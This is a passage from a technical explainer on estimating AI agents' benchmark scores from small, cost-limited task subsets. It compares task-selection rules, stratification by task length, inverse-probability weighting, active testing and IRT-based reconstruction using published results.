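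*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) ranks tasks without regard to price but considers price when selecting them. It is meant to help developers check cheaply whether a change to a coding agent made it better or worse. The method uses published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks, each attempted four times by 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort. For each task, Conn drew one of the four runs at random for every combination and correlated the results with the combinations' scores on the full benchmark. He repeated this 10,000 times and ranked the tasks by the fifth percentile of the correlations, so a task ranks high only if one run per combination almost always tracks the full-benchmark scores well.

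The selection then goes down the list and takes every task that fits the remaining budget. In Conn's example the budget is $0.65, at the published prices of a small model. The tasks ranked 1 to 7 all fit, so price doesn't affect those choices, and they leave less than 6 cents. The tasks ranked 8 to 24 each cost more than that, so the eighth and last task selected is number 25.

That matters little when it affects one task in eight. It would matter more in a bank with a few very expensive tasks, where the budget could run low before the scan reached them. Reserving part of the budget for long tasks would prevent this. Conn accepts that his scan may miss better combinations because he wants a rule that is easy to inspect. He hasn't compared it with random or cheapest-first selection at equal cost, so it is unknown whether it does better than they do.

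Ignoring price also doesn't protect tasks that no agent can do. Conn sets the correlation to zero when every run of a task gets the same result, which puts the task near the bottom of the list. His budgets were also unreliable. The eight selected tasks cost 1.5 to 3.5 times the published estimate when he ran them in a different scaffold with the same model and reasoning effort.

In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared methods for selecting tasks from OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. They describe each task by earlier agents' scores on it, and look for a subset whose mix of score patterns resembles that of the full benchmark. To find one, they minimise energy distance, which is small when the selected tasks' score patterns are close to those of the full set but not too close to one another. The software starts from 100 different subsets and swaps tasks one at a time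 as long as the distance falls.

The comparison left out each of nine agents in turn, used the other eight agents' results to choose 32 of 295 tasks, and predicted the score of the agent left out.

| Method | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy distance | 4.42 |
| Random within difficulty strata | 5.08 |
| Random | 5.95 |
| IRT-based selection | 8.08 |

The IRT method did worse than random selection. Its estimates of task difficulty were based on only eight agents, and it assumed a single ability with equal discrimination. The gap between the two best methods is probably too small to trust. In a separate test of subset sizes, the energy method's error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks, 2.16 with 50 and 4.21 with 51, so changing the subset size by one task changed the error by more than the gap between any two of the three best methods. Random selection within strata is much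 simpler and nearly as good.

The energy method chose tasks to match the full benchmark's pattern of scores, without using prices or times. The 50 tasks that the team finally selected make up 16.9% of the benchmark and took 15.1% of the agents' total time, so the method didn't skew the test much towards quick tasks.

Such savings may be smaller on longer tasks. To keep the agents in almost the same order, Aggarwal and colleagues needed 50 of the 295 OSWorld tasks but 52 of the 63 OSWorld 2.0 tasks in their data. However, 26 of 143 tasks were enough on CUA-World, which also tests long computer work. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.95, which is strict for seven agents because it allows only one pair of neighbours to change places.

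### Why length needs its own strata

Stratifying tasks by difficulty doesn't guarantee that a test will include long ones if the evaluator favors cheap tasks within each stratum. Suppose the hardest stratum contains 30 eight-hour tasks that cost $25 each and ten short puzzles that cost $1 each, all equally difficult and informative. An evaluator who needs eight tasks from this stratum and ranks them by information per dollar will choose eight puzzles. Her test can therefore cover every level of difficulty and still contain no long tasks.

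Grouping tasks by length is also more stable than grouping them by pass rate. As agents improve, a task can move from the hardest bin to the easiest within a year or two, while the time a skilled person needs for it stays much the same. Pass-rate bins also put every task that no agent has solved into the same group, whether it takes a person 20 minutes or 20 hours.

Difficulty strata are still useful, because an average score is more precise when the tasks within each stratum have similar pass rates. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, and errors in the human times can be as large as the distance between neighbouring bands in the example bank. The evaluator can use a few wide length bands and divide each into easier and harder tasks where she has enough results. She can't divide them very finely, because she gets only nine eight-hour tasks for $500 under the survey allocation, and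 three levels of difficulty would leave three tasks in each.

### When the bank has few long tasks

No selection rule can make up for long tasks missing from the bank. Suppose the bank has only three eight-hour tasks, and the evaluator wants the agent's success rate on eight-hour work in general. Running each task ten times would cost $750 and might add little information about other eight-hour tasks, because agents often pass or fail a given task consistently, as GPT-5 did on most of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours.

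If the agent always passes a third of eight-hour tasks, always fails another third and has an even chance on the rest, running each of the bank's three tasks once gives a standard error of 29 percentage points. Running each task ten times only reduces it to 24 points, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from which three tasks are in the bank. Running 30 different tasks once each would cost the same $750 and give a standard error of 9 points. The tasks must also differ in kind, since several versions of one problem add little more than repeated runs.

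A shortage of long tasks also lowers their weight W in the survey rule. If only 4 of 200 tasks were long and the rest were split evenly between short and medium, the rule would assign long tasks a quarter of one attempt from a $100 budget. That allocation is correct for estimating the bank's average score, to which long tasks contribute only 2%. An evaluator who cares about long work has to set the weights herself to match the work she wants the result to describe. If she gives long tasks a weight of one third, they get about three attempts again, but her result then describes a different mix of work from the benchmark's average.

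## How can scores from a skewed selection be corrected?

An average score must be corrected for a skewed choice of tasks, but an ability estimate needs no correction if success on all the tasks depends on a single ability and the evaluator knows their difficulties. For example, if an agent solves 90% of a benchmark's 80 short tasks and 20% of its 20 long ones, its score on the full benchmark is 76%. An evaluator who runs only 18 of the short tasks and 2 of the long ones can expect 16.2 + 0.4 = 16.6 passes, a raw score of 83%.

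Errors of this size occur on real agent benchmarks. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* compares the raw pass rate on 20 tasks with the full score for 65 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The raw pass rate was off by an average of 7.3 percentage points with random tasks and 13.2 points with the 20 most informative tasks, slightly more than with only the five most informative. On SWE-bench Verified, however, informative tasks gave a slightly smaller error than random ones (7.2 points against 8.2), so the effect of choosing informative tasks depends on the benchmark. Neither selection took price into account.

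### Weighting the results

The simplest repair is to weight the strata as a pollster would:

score = 0.8 × short pass rate + 0.2 × long pass rate

On average this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, the true score. The variance formula for strata gives the uncertainty:

variance = 0.8² × 0.09/18 + 0.2² × 0.16/2 = 0.0032 + 0.0032

The weighted score's standard error is therefore 8 percentage points. The two long results make up a tenth of the sample but contribute half of the variance. The raw score has a standard error of 7 points, but it is 7 points too high on average. Four times as many attempts in the same proportions would halve the weighted score's standard error to 4 points, but the raw score would still be 7 points too high on average.

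In practice the evaluator doesn't know that the agent solves 20% of long tasks, and she has only two results from which to estimate that rate. There is a 64% chance that the agent fails both tasks. If it does, the weighted score is about 72%, with an estimated standard error of only 5.7 points, because the variance formula uses the observed 0% success rate and so assigns no variance to the long tasks. But after two failures in two attempts, an exact 95% interval for the success rate on long tasks runs from 0% to 84%.

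Weighting also works when every task has its own chance of selection. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) traces the method, inverse-probability weighting, to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Each result counts in proportion to 1 divided by the probability that its task entered the sample:

score = (1/N) × sum of (result / probability of selection)

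N is the number of tasks in the benchmark, and a result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the evaluator draws at random within each stratum, a short task has an 18/80 chance of selection and a long task has a 2/20 chance. Each short result then represents about 4.4 tasks and each long result represents 10, which reproduces the stratum weights.

A common check on such weights is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which falls when a few results carry most of the weight. Here it is high, at 18 out of 20, even though the test contains only two long tasks, so the evaluator should also count the results in each length band.

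The method requires every task to have had some chance of selection. A greedy rule, which always takes the task with the most information per dollar, gives the top task a probability of 1 and every other task a probability of 0. If it selects 20 short tasks, the evaluator has no results from long tasks to weight up, and her 90% score describes only the 80 short tasks. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) reweights agent tasks to test whether a comparison depends on the task mix, and it states the same limit, that its method covers only task types in the sample.

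Mixing in random draws makes it possible for long tasks to be selected. Suppose that on each of 20 draws the evaluator picks a random short task with probability 0.8, as a stand-in for the greedy rule, and a random task from the whole benchmark with probability 0.2. Each short task then has a 1.2% chance per draw and each long task 0.2%, compared with 1% under even sampling, so the evaluator weights each short result by 0.83 and each long one by 5. The weighted score is correct on average, with a standard error of 10.5 points, compared with 9.6 for 20 plain random draws.

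A single test of this kind can still give a very inaccurate score. It has a 44% chance of including no long task. If the agent passes 90% of the short tasks, the weighted score is 75% with no long task, 71% with one long failure and 96% with one long success. Two long successes would give an impossible 118%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of draws keeps the score below 100%, but a test without long tasks then gives 90% again. A fixed quota of randomly drawn long tasks prevents the number of long tasks from varying by chance.

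The evaluator also has to know the selection probabilities, which is hard unless she designed the sampling herself. *Correctness Conditioning* gives an example from research on whether language models' written reasoning is faithful. The sample contained only questions the model had answered correctly, so the researchers had to estimate each question's chance of inclusion from its number of reasoning steps. The resulting weights removed only 23% of the error, and a more flexible estimate removed 34%. An evaluator who drops expensive runs and then weights the rest faces a similar problem.

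### Active testing

In machine learning, the weighted approach goes by the name of active testing. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, wanted to estimate a classifier's error when labelling test examples is expensive. They drew examples at random, but with higher probability where they expected larger errors. Without weights, this makes a classifier look worse than it is. They corrected for it with an estimator that Farquhar and colleagues had developed earlier:

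error = (1/M) × sum of v·L

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1)

N is the number of examples in the pool, M the number labelled, m the position of a draw in the sequence, L the error on the drawn example and q its probability of being chosen at that draw. If every remaining example is equally likely to be chosen, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and all weights are 1. The extra terms are needed because the tester never draws the same example twice. For the first of the 20 draws in the mixed scheme above, they change the weights from 0.83 and 5 to 0.87 and 4.2.

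For the 80/20 benchmark, active testing would favour long tasks, whereas the rule that divides by cost favours short ones. An agent fails a long task eight times as often as a short one, so each long task would be eight times as likely to be drawn first. Long tasks would therefore make up two thirds of first draws, although they are only a fifth of the benchmark. This sampling is efficient if every attempt costs the same, as Kossen and colleagues assume for labels.

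On image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the simpler datasets and about half as many for a harder one. These savings depend on predicting where the errors will be. In a later comparison, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) found that plain random sampling beat the weighted estimator on two image datasets, probably because the predicted errors tracked the real ones poorly. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) describes a related failure with language models, in which a two-stage draw produced some tiny selection probabilities that made the weights volatile. Kossen and colleagues limit this risk by giving every example a minimum selection probability.

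No published study seems to have applied these weights to an agent benchmark. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to models that generate text, and notes that earlier versions were built for classification and often need internal data that commercial models don't expose. Among the representative adaptive methods in Ling and colleagues' survey, the one for coding agents reports an IRT ability instead of a weighted score. The estimator could in principle be used for agents, since it needs only a result and a selection probability for each attempt. But its savings come from large numbers of draws, and agent evaluators can rarely afford to run many long tasks.

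### Filling in the missing results

The other approach is to use the agent's estimated ability θ to predict its results on the tasks it never attempted:

score = (observed passes + sum of predicted chances on the other tasks) / N

This method works with any selection rule, including a greedy one, so evaluators may be tempted to use it for a test with no long tasks. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 short tasks from the 80/20 benchmark and knows from earlier results how much harder the long tasks are. If every task has a discrimination of 1, the reconstruction depends on the short results as follows.

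| Short tasks passed, out of 20 | Predicted success on long tasks | Reconstructed score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 14% | 71% |
| 18 | 20% | 76% |
| 19 | 35% | 83% |

Passing one more short task raises the agent's predicted success rate on all 20 long tasks from 20% to 35%, although the agent has attempted none of them. If the agent could solve 60% of the long tasks, its true score would be 84%, but the reconstructed score would still be 76%. The predicted rate for long tasks comes entirely from the IRT model and the agents used to fit it.

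*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* is the most thorough trial of this method on an agent. The agent answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users, and a full run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The researchers fitted their models to 287 runs from the first four weeks, then tried to reconstruct the full scores of 287 later runs. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

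| Questions run | Random sample | Fixed strata, weighted | Fixed strata, blended with IRT | Adaptive, one ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 6.37 | 5.51 | 9.79 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.37 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Adaptive testing with a model that assumes a single ability was less accurate than random sampling for tests of up to 75 questions. With a model that assumes several abilities, it was more accurate than random sampling at every test size, with errors of 1.97 points at 100 questions and 1.03 at 200. The single-ability model was probably too simple for this agent, and that flaw affects every result it predicts. The choice of model matters less in longer tests because observed results replace more of the predictions.

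For the fixed strata, the researchers sorted questions by difficulty, divided them into groups, and ran the middle question of each. The blended version averages the weighted score with the IRT reconstruction, giving the weighted score a share of

λ = b² / (σ²/(4n) + b²)

where b is the typical error of the reconstruction, σ² the variance of single results and n the number of questions run. (The 4 is an adjustment taken from earlier work.) With b at 3 points and σ² at 0.18, the weighted score gets 29% of the weight after 20 questions and 80% after 200. The formula treats the weighted score as noisy but unbiased. It therefore offers no protection if the strata leave out long tasks.

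The team deployed the fixed strata despite their larger errors, because everyone can then run the same questions in parallel and compare results question by question. The same 200 questions also worked without refitting on 299 runs of five other agent families, where the blend had an error of 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random samples. A cruder method, which reuses old results for questions that agents nearly always pass or nearly always fail, did worse than random sampling at comparable sample sizes. On a benchmark with long tasks, it would keep marking previously unsolved tasks as failures even after a better agent could solve them.

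The study doesn't break its errors down by length or price, so the reconstruction could be poor for the longest questions even if the overall score is good. In the 80/20 benchmark, a 10-point error on long tasks shifts the total by only 2 points.

Conn uses a simpler reconstruction that doesn't estimate abilities. For each selected coding task, he fits a line that predicts the full-benchmark score from the fraction of the task's tests passed. He then averages these predictions, giving more weight to tasks with smaller errors. He warns that tracking past scores doesn't make a small set of tasks as broad as the full benchmark.

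*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* uses agents' traces as well as their passes and failures. A trace records everything an agent did during an attempt. A language model summarises each trace under six headings, such as how the agent found the relevant code, and software converts the summaries into numbers. Agents that work in similar ways end up close together, and a regression predicts a new agent's score from its position among earlier agents. A weighted average then combines this prediction with the IRT reconstruction.

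The researchers left out all agents built on the same model family to simulate the arrival of a new model. The errors below are in percentage points and are for randomly chosen tasks.

| Tasks run | SWE-bench Verified, IRT alone | With traces | Terminal-Bench 2.0, IRT alone | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

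Traces help most when the agent has run very few tasks. Guessing the average score of earlier agents would give an error of 13.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 15.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Using one task with its trace is a clear improvement over that guess on SWE-bench Verified and a modest one on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Most of the benefit is gone by 20 tasks, and when the software chose the 20 most informative SWE-bench tasks, traces added nothing.

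Traces of short tasks might reveal habits that matter on long ones, such as checking work before submitting. But the prediction for long tasks still assumes that agents with similar habits on short tasks perform similarly on long ones.

### Combining weights with predictions

An evaluator can start from the predictions and use a random sample to correct them. Statisticians call this augmented inverse-probability weighting, which *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) sets out for experiments that adapt as they run. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, apply the idea to benchmarks:

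score = average prediction over all N tasks + average of (result − prediction) / (N·q)

Here q is the probability of selecting the attempted task at its draw. Suppose the IRT model predicts 90% on short tasks and, wrongly, 50% on long ones, for a predicted score of 82% overall. In a random sample from each stratum, the short results match the predictions on average, but the long results average 30 points below them. Long tasks are a fifth of the benchmark, so the correction is −6 points and the estimate returns to 76%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, as long as every task has a chance of being selected.

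Good predictions make the weighted score more precise. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues show that predictions, when used optimally, multiply the score's variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weighted score and the same weighted score computed from predictions. In the 80/20 example, this lowers the standard error from 8 points to 5.7 if ρ is 0.7, but only to 7.6 if ρ is 0.3. Relying too heavily on weak predictions makes the score less precise. When results and predictions vary by similar amounts, subtracting the full prediction improves precision only if ρ is above 0.5, and subtracting half of it does so only if ρ is above 0.25.

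For the evaluator's stratified sample, ρ depends on how well the model predicts which long tasks the agent will pass. A model that gives every long task the same 20% chance adds nothing, because the strata already account for the difference between short and long tasks. Predictions based only on human completion time would therefore help little within a narrow length band. Predictions based on earlier agents' results on each task could help more.

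On two large collections of questions, Wu, Nair and Candès matched the precision of uniform sampling with up to five times fewer questions. They note that the method also fits suites of agent tasks, but they did not test it on any. A later paper, *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026), removes repeated draws of the same item and tests the method on eight datasets, where simpler methods such as uniform sampling sometimes did better.

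The guarantee is also weak for small tests. One default setting reserves 5% of the probability in each draw for uniform sampling. In the 80/20 benchmark, a selection rule that otherwise avoided long tasks would pick one on 1% of draws. An evaluator would expect 12 long results from 1,200 draws, but with 20 draws she has an 82% chance of getting none. The confidence intervals are also valid only for large samples.

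With very few attempts, pure prediction may be more accurate. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that predicts every missing error and applies no weights. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that this method was more accurate in some of their smallest tests, but its bias became a disadvantage as the number of labels grew. For a test with two long tasks, the evaluator has to choose between a noisy measurement of long-task success and a steadier estimate that is mostly assumption.

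### What a report of the test should state

A single corrected score doesn't show how much it depends on long tasks, so the evaluator should publish the results for each length band. For example, if the agent in her test passes 16 of the 18 short tasks at $1 per attempt and neither of the 2 long ones at $20 per attempt, she would report the pass rate and cost for each group separately.

| Length band | Tasks in benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Pass rate (95% interval) | Spending |
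|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 18 | 16 | 89% (65–99%) | $18 |
| Long | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0% (0–84%) | $40 |

The raw score is 80% and the weighted score is 71%, but the last row matters more to anyone interested in long tasks. She has spent over two thirds of her money on that row and still can't tell whether the agent never succeeds on those tasks or usually does. Huang warns that a partial run can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks, and a table like this makes that visible. The spending per band doesn't show what a full run would cost. Srinivasan and Menzies found that estimating that cost requires a separate random sample.

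If she reports an ability estimate, she should give its standard error at several ability levels, because a single average would hide how much the error varies. For the 88-task, $100 test described earlier, the standard error rises from 0.27 for an agent with a 49-minute time horizon to 0.87 for one with a 24-hour horizon.

She should also report the longest task the agent attempted and the longest it passed, measured in human time. Any figure for longer tasks is a prediction, so she should label it as one and state what share of the score comes from predicted results. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping a complete log of the test path. For weighting, that log must include each task's selection probability when it was drawn, which is often impossible to reconstruct later.
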